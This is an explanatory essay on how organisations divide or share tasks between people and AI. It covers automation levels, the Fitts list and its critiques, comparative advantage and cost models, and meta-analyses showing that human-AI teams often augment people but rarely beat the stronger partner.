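# Dividing Tasks Between People and AI, or Working Together: Effects on Performance and Human Skill

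## What it means to divide a task and what it means to share it

An organisation that brings AI into work people already do can, broadly, either divide the work, so that the AI does some parts or some cases and people do the rest, or share it, so that both contribute to the same piece of work. Engineers have argued over versions of this choice since the 1950s, starting with aviation. The choice affects the quality of the results, both on an ordinary day and when the machine fails. It also affects what people can still do without the machine, which is harder to see and which many comparisons never measure.

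### One clinic, four arrangements

A lung cancer screening clinic uses each person's chest scan to decide whether to call them back for more tests. That whole job is the *task*. Its *subtasks* are finding anything suspicious in the images, measuring it, comparing it with last year's scan, judging how likely cancer is, deciding on the recall, and sending the letter. A *case* is one run through the task, here one person's scan. The clinic can divide the work by subtask or by case.

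*Division of tasks* means that the doctor and the AI each handle different subtasks or different cases. The clinic divides by case if the AI clears the plainly normal scans without human review and the doctor reads the rest. This is called *selective automation* because the AI decides some cases alone and sends the others to people. The clinic could instead divide by subtask and have the AI measure every spot while the doctor does everything else.

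In *joint work*, the person and the AI both contribute to the same subtask or decision. For example, the AI drafts the report on a scan, the doctor strikes out a sentence, and the AI redrafts, so no part of the report is wholly the work of either. *Assisted judgement* is a narrower kind of joint work in which the AI gives a prediction or advice and the person decides. For example, software circles suspicious areas on a scan, and the doctor looks at the same scan and makes the diagnosis.

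Under *supervision*, the AI reads every scan and issues every result, while a doctor monitors it and can step in. This is strictly a division by subtask, but the doctor's contribution can range from substantial to none. A doctor who watches results scroll past without seeing the images is supervising in name only. *Meaningful involvement* requires the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

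Whether a task is divided or shared depends on what people do, and this can change even when the software and the screen stay the same. If a doctor searches the whole scan and also looks at the areas the AI has circled, the doctor and the AI share the search. If the doctor gets busy and starts looking only inside the circles, the AI alone does the searching, and the clinic has begun dividing the task without anyone deciding to.

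Older research on machine control uses slightly different categories. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes sharing control, where a human and a computer work on one function at the same time, from trading control, where only one of them handles the function at a time and they switch. Airline pilots trade control with the automation, dividing tasks according to the time or situation. They usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may give vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

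Inagaki then lists three kinds of sharing. In extension, the machine adds to a person's ability, as power steering does. Relief lightens the person's load, as when a lane-keeping system adds some torque to the driver's own steering. Partitioning splits the function into complementary parts, so that the driver steers and the computer holds the speed. Inagaki counts partitioning as sharing, but by the definitions above it is a division of tasks. Textbooks still use the same three kinds. In *Automation*, a chapter of their introduction to human-computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) give the spell checker as an example of partitioning, because it highlights the misspelled word and leaves the correction to the writer. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present the older argument over which arrangement is better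 as a live debate for cars.

### Stages and levels

Automation is a matter of degree, though people often ask whether a job "is automated" as if the answer were yes or no. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. The clinic's circling software barely qualifies, because the doctor still reads the scan. Hornbæk and colleagues use a looser definition, which includes any device that does all or part of something a person did or conceivably could do. Under that definition, both the circling software and a system that reads every scan and sends every letter qualify. Neither definition distinguishes degrees of automation among the systems that qualify.

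Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer description. They split what a machine can take over into four stages, modelled roughly on how a person handles information, and then asked how far the machine goes within each one. In the clinic the stages might look like this:

| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
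|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software stores the images; the doctor looks up earlier ones | Software fetches earlier scans and puts urgent cases first |
| Analysing it | Software measures a spot the doctor picks out | Software finds every spot and estimates the chance of cancer |
| Choosing | Software lists the options: recall, rescan in a year, discharge | Software picks one |
| Acting | Software fills in a letter for staff to check and post | Software books the appointment and sends the letter |

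The step from analysing to choosing is easy to miss. Hornbæk and colleagues say the difference lies in values, because a system that chooses must rely on assumptions, stated or not, about how bad each outcome would be. An estimate that a spot has a 4% chance of being cancer is analysis, but a rule that recalls everyone above 3% also depends on a judgment about how many healthy people the clinic may frighten to find one tumour.

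Automating the information-gathering stage is not always harmless. Inagaki describes an engine that catches fire during takeoff. The sensors detect the fire, but the alarm bell doesn't ring until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed since it reached takeoff decision speed. There are good reasons to spare the crew an alarm at that moment, but the machine's settings still determine what the pilots know. A reading list that moves "normal" scans to the bottom can likewise determine what a doctor knows.

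How much the computer does within a stage is usually measured on a ten-level scale that began in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The levels below follow Inagaki's simplified version, applied to the clinic's recall decision. At level 1 the doctor gets no help. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the doctor approves, and at level 6 it sends the letter unless the doctor vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the doctor afterwards, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its rules provide for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the doctor.

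If a doctor does nothing, no letters go out at level 5, but all of them go out at level 6. A clinic at level 5 and a clinic at level 6 could both truthfully report that "AI recommends and a doctor has the final word."

Real systems usually have a different level of automation at each stage. The collision-avoidance system in airliners automates the first three stages by tracking nearby aircraft, predicting a collision and picking a manoeuvre. It then calls out an instruction such as "climb", but it cannot move the aircraft, so the last stage is left to the pilots. They are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, and may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts the system at level 4.

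Automation can matter at the last stage of a task, when an action is carried out. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilots reacted at once to a ground-proximity alert, but they did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier while they still meant to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that automatically retracted the brake when the pilot applied full thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting both at once. This argument supports a high level of automation for one small action, while the pilots still make nearly all the decisions.

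Researchers often use a single term, *degree of automation*, to compare how automated systems are. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), following earlier work by Christopher Wickens and others, explains that the degree rises when the machine goes to a higher level within a stage or takes on a later stage. An alarm that names the specific fault has a higher degree than a general warning light, and an alarm that also advises what to do has a higher degree still. The definition cannot rank every pair of systems. If clinic A has superb automatic analysis but no automatic choosing, while clinic B has crude analysis that feeds straight into a recommendation, neither clearly has the higher degree.

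*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts an objection to the ladder from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who rejects its suggestion that the more a machine does, the less control a person has. He treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a design can score high on both. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation but leaves the photographer in command of the picture. The objection is fair, though it works best where the automated parts serve a choice that stays with the person. If the question is who decides on the recall, giving one party more of the decision does leave less for the other.

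### Three baselines

A clinic that says its new arrangement is "better" should say what it is better than. That comparison requires measuring the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and both together.

Suppose that among the people screened there are 100 with cancer. The doctor alone finds 80, the AI alone finds 90, and the doctor using the AI finds 86, all with the same number of false alarms. Researchers call this *augmentation*, because the pair finds more cancers than the doctor alone. They reserve *synergy* for a pair that beats the better of the two, and this pair finds four fewer cancers than the AI alone. These numbers are invented, but Tong reports that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, and to show a real gain in creating content.

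Experiments differ in which baselines they include. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and varied who did each part. Performance was worse when human and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone, a result that could be detected only by including both solo conditions. Manzey and colleagues had one group working by hand and three groups working with different aids, but no condition in which an aid worked without a person. Their design can show whether the aids improved the operators' performance, but not whether operators with an aid did better than the aid would have done alone.

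Software that circles spots doesn't decide which patients to recall, so to get a baseline for "AI alone" somebody must choose the score above which a circle counts as a recall. A badly chosen cut-off will make the pair look better by comparison than it should. If the clinic divides the work by case, the comparison has to cover all the scans, because a doctor who now reads only the hard ones will make more errors per scan than before, even if their ability hasn't changed. The three accuracy figures also leave out the doctor's time, so they won't show the benefit of an arrangement that finds the same cancers in half the time.

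### Performance with the machine and skill without it

All three baselines cover only results on the day of the test, so they don't show how a year of working in a given arrangement affects the doctor.

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues illustrates the difference. They had 56 engineering students manage a simulated space capsule's life-support system, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One group diagnosed and managed the faults by hand. A second group had an aid that named the fault, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The aids improved performance and lowered the workload compared with working by hand. But when the students had to return to manual control, the group whose aid had done the most had trouble. The experiment would have missed this problem if it had ended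 while the aids were still running.

A person who does badly just after the machine stops may have lost track of what was going on, which is a problem of attention and can pass in minutes. Their ability may instead have faded from lack of practice, which is *skill decay*. Or they may never have had the ability, because the machine did the work that would have taught it, which is *failure to acquire skill*. None of the students had used the simulation before the study, so their trouble can hardly have been the decay of skills built over a long career.

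To find out how the AI affects its doctors' skill, the clinic would have to test them on new scans with the AI off, once before it is introduced and again a year later, and compare them with doctors who spent the year without it. The usual measure, how well doctors do with the AI on, cannot replace that test because it could rise every year while their unaided reading got steadily worse.

### Whether the two can be kept apart over time

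This section has so far treated each arrangement as fixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) argues that in practice the arrangements change, because automation, where a machine takes over a human task, and augmentation, where people collaborate closely with a machine on it, each tend to bring on the other. Augmentation here means joint work, whether or not the results improve. Tong calls the field's vocabulary chaotic, with some reason. The paper was a response to three popular business books whose combined advice to managers was to prefer augmentation, and it concludes that a firm cannot simply pick one.

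The first part of the argument is that firms move between sharing a task and automating it over time. The rules of a complex task aren't known at first, so experts have to work with the machine to find them, and then the firm can automate. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, experienced recruiters spent a year working with an AI system to identify which features of a candidate predicted good performance and to remove biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining combinations that a system drew from a database of 1.7 million fragrances, after which the system generated the ideas by itself. But conditions change, and people then have to rework the automated system, for example if bankers come to need data-science skills that played no part in the old employee records.

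Automating idea generation at Symrise created joint work between the perfumers and the system in the tasks before and after it. The perfumers had to enter the customer's wishes in a form the system could use, and adjust them when the output was disappointing. After choosing a formula, they refined it with the system, sometimes through hundreds of rounds.

This is thin evidence, because the paper is a review essay and its cases are second-hand accounts of firms that were pleased with their projects. The claim that the cycle will continue indefinitely relies on what machines could not do at the time, and some of those limits no longer apply. It is no longer fair to describe AI as confined to the single task it was trained for, now that one language model can draft contracts and write software. If an AI can rework an outdated model by itself, the task may never return to people. The point about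 responsibility has held up better because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Somebody has to set the objectives and answer for the result, and Raisch and Krakowski argue that people can do so only if they keep some involvement and control.

Dividing a task and sharing it therefore lead into one another, but Raisch and Krakowski accept that for a given task at a given moment the choice is one or the other. The distinction still works if the task and date are specified. "Doctors and AI work together here" might describe a clinic where doctors corrected the circles the AI drew on scans for two years, then let it clear the easy scans alone, then went back to checking everything when a new scanner changed the images. Those are three arrangements, each with its own baselines. The last change also assumes that the doctors can still read an easy scan unaided. Raisch and Krakowski warn that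 firms that rely on automation lose the human skills they would need to change course.

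## Giving each function to whoever does it better

The oldest rule for dividing work between people and machines is to give each function to whichever does it better. Engineers trace it to a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). The US Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment and wanted to know which research on human operators to fund. Ten psychologists from eight laboratories studied the existing system in the summer of 1950, then revised their draft with suggestions from more than 25 other experts. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the report, and its comparison of what people and machines each do better is now called the Fitts list, though all ten psychologists signed as joint authors.

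The group could imagine four futures for the human controller. There might be no controller at all, or only a monitor who took over when the machine failed. A controller might do a few critical functions inside a semi-automatic system, or go on doing most of the critical work with better displays and computers. To choose among these, the group needed to know what each side was good at, and they summed up their answer in 11 statements:

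| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
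| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Later writers called this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The group described some entries as little better than informed opinion, but others were based on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight. Once they could see the instrument panel, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft.

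The report is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its claims concern "present-day machines", and Fitts and his nine colleagues wrote that they could not foresee what engineers might build later. They doubted that people could monitor a complex automatic system and take control when it broke down, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. They suspected that people cope better with overload than machines do, because automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely in disasters where human operators would probably have got some calls through. They also warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may become less skilled at flying by hand. The list leaves out money, but the group thought that for any fixed budget there was probably one best combination of people and machines. That combination might not give every function to the better performer.

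### What the rule takes for granted

Anyone who uses the list as a design rule relies on three premises:

1. A designer can separate the job into functions.
2. A designer can compare people with machines on each function.
3. Giving one function to a machine leaves the others unchanged.

Some jobs are easy to divide. A pilot landing on instruments in 1951 had to compare the aircraft's course with its heading and work out which heading to fly. A radar operator on the ground could do this instead and radio the pilot headings and rates of descent. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) tested a division of labor in a physical task where either the person or a robot could control position, and either could control force. Participants preferred controlling position and leaving force to the robot over the reverse, and they rated this split as more useful and satisfying than working unassisted. This is consistent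 with the 1951 list, which includes applying force smoothly and precisely among the things machines do better. But position and force are unusually easy to assign to separate controllers.

In the screening clinic, a doctor who measures a spot is also judging whether it is a spot and where it ends. Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen's objection to the Fitts list applies here. They argue that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms (quoted in De Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). A practical test is to list what one side would have to tell the other at the handover. If that includes nearly everything the first side knows, dividing the job there will save little.

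The best-known early attack on the premise about comparison was Nehemiah Jordan's *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems* (1963), which tried to explain why a decade of work had produced no usable method. Jordan accepted the facts in the list but argued that comparing a person with a machine means describing the person in a machine's terms. To the extent that the description fits, a machine can replace the person, so designers who follow the comparison fully will remove people from every system. Jordan held that people and machines are complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

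Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it as well or better, so the lack of such a device only showed how little psychologists understood. De Winter and Dodou reply that this paradox doesn't apply to the list, because it includes human abilities, such as induction, that nobody can describe mechanically. Their reply is less convincing now, because machines can take over functions that nobody knows how to describe. Engineers have since trained systems on examples to recognise faces and draft contracts, without first working out how people do either.

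Jordan's objection is also weaker against measured results than against lists of abilities. The clinic can test the doctor and the AI separately without any theory of how either finds cancers, but it can't measure "judgement" in general this way. Two performers can also be both comparable and complementary, since an AI that finds more cancers than the doctor may still miss some that the doctor catches.

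### Handing over one function changes the rest

The third premise is the weakest. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that counting who does what cannot work, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask instead how to make people and automation work together. Critics of the list call its assumption the "substitution myth". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) extends the criticism to the AI tools that user interface designers now use.

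*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites a study of operating theatres that had introduced new technology for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call up that window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff called this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up each time. The hospital had given a machine the function of displaying blood pressure, but this also created new work for the technicians that a list of the old functions would not have included.

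When the 1951 report was written, most control centres had new flight progress boards, the panels on which controllers keep track of aircraft. The new layout hid the controller's work from the assistant, who could no longer help with much of the job or learn it by watching. The old boards had provided this training as a by-product, and nobody had deliberately removed it. Fitts and the others expected that the government might have to open special schools.

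Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that substitution works only where the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. The premise is therefore false as a general law. Lisanne Bainbridge gives a further reason to doubt it: automation leaves people whatever tasks the designer could not automate. But interactions vary in size. A program that fills in the address on a recall letter hardly changes how a doctor reads scans, whereas one that sorts the scans by urgency may change it a good deal. The clinic can find out by measuring the whole job before and after the change, not just the function it handed over.

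### A defence, and how the list has aged

De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function and are hard to test. A clinic could not use them to decide, for example, whether its AI should read the easy scans. The list does give explicit answers, and De Winter and Dodou treat it as a scientific theory that explains which functions end up automated. They think it does well by the usual standards for theories, such as simplicity and generality. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collected data and ran routine controls, while people diagnosed, planned and decided. De Winter and Dodou add that the 1951 group saw the problems of monitoring and lost skill decades before the critics who wrote about them.

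They are right about the history, but it gives a designer little reason to follow the rule, because explaining past allocations does not justify the next one. The regularity they find at its core, that a function goes to the machine once the machine surpasses the person, is of little use until someone specifies what the machine does better and what the drawbacks are. Fitts was harsher, and by 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The list lasted partly because it lacked a rival. A review in 1997 found that practitioners used it, or variants of it, more than any other allocation technique, and Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, saw little progress on the problem in more than 60 years.

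De Winter and Dodou conceded that machines had caught up on some of the 11 statements, but they still assigned pattern perception, induction and improvisation to people in highly automated systems. By 2026 AI has overturned most of that. People were already losing their advantage in pattern perception in 2011, when computers could beat them at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions. People have also lost their advantage in recalling relevant facts from a huge store, at least for facts that somebody has written down. The 1951 group reported that nobody had built a machine capable of induction, and gave the idea behind Einstein's theory as an example. Machine learning is induction, since the program extracts a rule from examples without a programmer stating it, and AI systems now find new results in mathematics and science.

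The group illustrated human flexibility with the many ways they could have written the paragraph they were writing. They thought a machine would try only the solutions its designer had planned for. A language model will now rewrite that paragraph fifty ways on request, and a coding agent changes its approach when a test fails. Judgement is harder to assess. The group meant handling a case by drawing on similar but not identical past ones, and AI now does this well in many fields. If judgement also includes setting the clinic's threshold for a recall, tests of ability can't settle who should do it, because that is a question of authority.

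Even without AI, better sensors made the entry about faint light and sound outdated. People have kept more of their lead in physical work, which the human column did not include. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perceiving, moving and handling objects, which people find effortless, often take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic take relatively little.

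Ordinary computers still do everything in the machine column, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions and can make mistakes in long arithmetic that a pocket calculator gets right. Someone dividing up a task in 2026 is therefore often choosing among a person, an AI model and a conventional program.

### Better, or relatively better

Even if AI became better than people at everything on the list and all three premises held, it could still make sense to give people some of the tasks, because the time AI spends on one task is unavailable for others. Under the 1951 rule, however, people would get nothing to do.

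Take an invented office with two tasks, A and B. In an hour the AI can do 100 of A or 30 of B, and the person can do 10 of A or 15 of B. The AI has an *absolute advantage* in both, meaning that it does more of either per hour. But each B costs the AI 3.3 As that it could have done in the same time, and costs the person only two-thirds of an A. The person gives up less to do B, and so has a *comparative advantage* in it. If the office has one hour of each and needs 15 Bs, it has these choices:

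| AI's hour | Person's hour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Half on A, half on B | Idle | 50 A, 15 B |
| Half on A, half on B | All on A | 60 A, 15 B |
| All on A | All on B | 100 A, 15 B |

The first row follows the 1951 rule literally, so each function goes to the better performer. It yields half as many As as the last row, where the person does a task that the AI could do twice as fast.

People who write about AI and jobs often confuse comparative advantage with absolute advantage. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to find where humans keep a "comparative advantage" by checking whether a person does the subtask more effectively, whether the law or an institution requires a person, or whether the work loses its value if an AI does it. The first criterion is absolute advantage. An analyst who applied it would conclude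 that the person in the office has no advantage, and would miss the best arrangement.

### When AI hours are cheap

The person should do B because the AI's hours are scarce. If the office can buy as many AI hours as it likes, putting the AI on B no longer takes it away from A, and the office only needs to compare what each arrangement costs.

Say the person costs $30 an hour, so that a B done by hand costs $2 and an A costs $3. If an AI hour costs more than $300, the person does both tasks more cheaply and should do both. Between $60 and $300, the AI is cheaper only for A, so the office should divide the tasks as in the last row of the table. Below $60, the AI is cheaper for both and should do both. At $3 an hour, the AI does a B for ten cents, and the person could match that only by working for $1.50 an hour.

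The person still has a comparative advantage in B, because the ratios have not changed. That advantage determines which task the office should give the person if the person works there, but it does not guarantee a living wage. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, finds more generally that people can remain cost-effective beside a more capable AI if their wages reflect their productivity relative to the AI and the cost of computing, and if those wages still exceed what they could get elsewhere. Pay can fall well before jobs disappear. In one run of the model, all 14 people keep their jobs after AI firms enter the market, but specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 in the model's units.

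AI labor will not become equally plentiful for every task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* modifies economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. If some physical tasks need a very large share of the available computing power, people can go on doing them for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of computing power is bounded. An office might therefore have plenty of AI labor for paperwork but little for moving boxes.

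The calculation has so far assumed that the AI's Bs are as good as the person's. If only 40% of them are usable, the AI produces 12 good Bs an hour against the person's 15, and loses even its absolute advantage. Usually somebody also has to find out which ones are usable. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) builds this into its rule for when a firm gives a task to AI. Take a task that costs a person one hour at wage *w*. The firm uses AI if

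*pk/γ + wv ≤ w*

where *k* is the computing the task requires, including retries, *γ* is the AI's efficiency, *p* is the price of computing, and *v* is the hours of human review and correction for each acceptable result. Rearranged, the condition is *k ≤ γ(1 − v)w/p*. Cheaper computing brings more and more tasks within reach as long as *v* is below one. Once checking and fixing the AI's work takes as long as doing the task by hand, the right-hand side is zero and no price is low enough.

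In the office, a B takes the person four minutes, which costs $2. If an AI-made B costs ten cents and takes three minutes to check, the total falls to $1.60, though the person still spends three-quarters as much time on it. If the check takes four minutes, the total is $2.10, and the person should do B unaided. The model assumes that both methods end in the same accepted output. If the reviewer might miss a bad result, the office also has to include the expected cost of those errors.

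### Allocation that shifts during the work

The best division of tasks may change over the course of a day. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why designers should permanently assign a task to a person or a machine when either could often do it acceptably. Comparative advantage gives a reason to reassign tasks as the workload changes. When air traffic is heavy, a controller's time becomes more valuable, so it may be worth handing a routine task to a machine even if the machine does it slightly worse. The controller can take the task back when traffic eases.

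Designers have tried triggering the change with physiological signs of strain, measures of the person's performance, and models that predict workload. In 2008, Wu and colleagues published a system of the last kind, which estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and spaced out the car's messages accordingly. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations would work on real roads, where many other things affect the driver. These triggers all depend on the person or the situation, whereas some other systems pass a case to a person when the AI's confidence in its answer is low.

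Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested moving a task from automation to people and back in a flight simulator. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the automation missed a fault. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring badly did this. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout. Everyone caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before.

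Comparing who handles engine gauges better would not have led to that arrangement, because the comparison gives one answer and no reason to reverse it for ten minutes. The benefit involved the third premise, since doing one function by hand changed how well people did another, watching the automation. The experimenters triggered the change at a set time or based on past performance. Their result is evidence that moving a task back and forth can help, but they did not test whether a machine can judge a person's workload well enough to choose the moment.

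## When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Giving each task to whoever has the comparative advantage gets more out of a set of tasks, but each task is still done only as well as one performer can do it. Working together might produce better results. A doctor could miss a tumour until the AI circles it, or recognise an old scar that the AI has mistaken for cancer. If this happened often enough, a clinic would have reason to use both on every scan, even if one was clearly stronger. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but most leave out a measurement needed to tell whether the pair beat its stronger member.

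### Augmentation without synergy

Suppose a person scores *H* alone, an AI scores *A* alone, and the two score *T* together. Augmentation means that they score higher together than the person does alone (*T* > *H*), and synergy means that they score higher together than the better of the two does alone (*T* > max(*H*, *A*)).

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran an experiment that found augmentation alone on one task and synergy as well on another. Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake, and others identified birds in photographs. Those working with the AI saw its prediction for each item and sometimes a note on how accurate it was for items of that kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the scores:

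| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A study that compared only people with and without the AI on the hotel reviews would find that the AI improved their performance by 14 percentage points. That gain is real, but a travel website would catch more fake reviews by using the AI alone. In the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

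The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks, but people's own accuracy differed. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If they made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews. People would have reached that figure only by knowing which answer to trust at every disagreement. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong, and that people who are good at identifying birds can tell.

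Augmentation is still the right test where law, ethics or safety prevents the AI from deciding alone, because *A* is then not an option. It can also make sense to keep a person who slightly lowers the average score but catches rare, disastrous errors. Otherwise, an organisation that has found only augmentation should ask why it isn't using the AI by itself.

### The average up to 2023

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many had several conditions or measures, so the review had 370 effect sizes, each a comparison between a pair and its baselines.

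Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the reviewers could not average the results directly. They converted each result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the difference. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 20, *g* is about 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When a lower number is better, as with minutes or errors, analysts reverse the sign, so a positive *g* always means the pair did better.

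As with the hotel reviews, the pairs on average did better than people alone (a difference of 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The pairs scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. The results therefore don't show that AI alone usually beat AI with a person. The negative figure appears only when each pair is compared with its stronger member, which was the AI in 249 comparisons and the person in 121. That comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs. The higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by chance, so a pair exactly as good as its better member would tend to come out a little below zero.

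That can't be the main explanation, because the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. Where the person was better alone, the pairs outperformed the person (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, the pairs did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If the person is stronger, the AI's advice only has to help more often than it misleads for the pair to beat the better of the two. A weaker person has to defer to the AI most of the time just to match it.

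Neither explaining the AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. The average effect was −0.27 for decision tasks and 0.19 for creative tasks, although the creative figure came from 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Results varied so much that an organisation can't predict its own from these averages. The pair was more accurate than its better member in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

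### The 2026 update

On October 26, 2026, the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor to their 2024 review in which AI agents do the whole review. The agents search for papers, screen and read them, extract and combine the numbers, and repeat the cycle as new studies appear. Starting from a set of known papers, they followed citations in both directions to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 to read in full, and kept 420. All 420 are peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, whereas the earlier review covered mostly older kinds of AI.

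| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| *g* against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes against the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| *g* against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence interval for augmentation runs from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The interval for synergy runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the pairs again did worse, on average, than their better member. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the synergy effect to −0.20.

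The two results rest on very different amounts of evidence. The 2024 review accepted only experiments that reported all three scores, while the update also accepts experiments that never tested the AI alone. Only 54 of the update's 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual, since researchers may be more likely to run that test on tasks with a clear right answer. Subtracting one *g* from the other would not show how far AI was ahead of people, because the two values come from largely different experiments.

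The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The test for the same pattern in the synergy results was not significant.

Even so, the update repeats the earlier finding with almost entirely new studies and a different kind of AI. In the 2024 data, the average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues called this a possible sign of progress, but the average is clearly negative again with generative AI.

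Synergy may stay hard to reach as AI improves. In the update, AI helped people more when it was stronger than they were, and its lead over them was mostly in decision tasks. But a stronger AI also gives the pair a better AI to beat, so the same improvement in a model can increase augmentation while making synergy less likely. Because peer review takes time, the models in these experiments are weaker than the best ones on sale in late 2026.

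### Whether dividing the work helps

Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and more synergy (*p* = 0.031) in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, than in the other experiments.

In 2024 they could say almost nothing about this, because only three experiments, with four effect sizes between them, divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and told the AI which features mattered, and the AI then assessed the patient. Together they were right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model learned to predict how well a person would classify each image and passed on those the person was likely to classify better. That raised accuracy to 84%, from 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, the AI wrote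 a summary and a person edited it. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote on their own.

Editing a draft is joint work under the earlier definition because the person and the AI both contribute to the same summary. Reviewers have to make many judgments like this when they sort experiments into "divided" and "not divided", and in the update an AI agent makes them.

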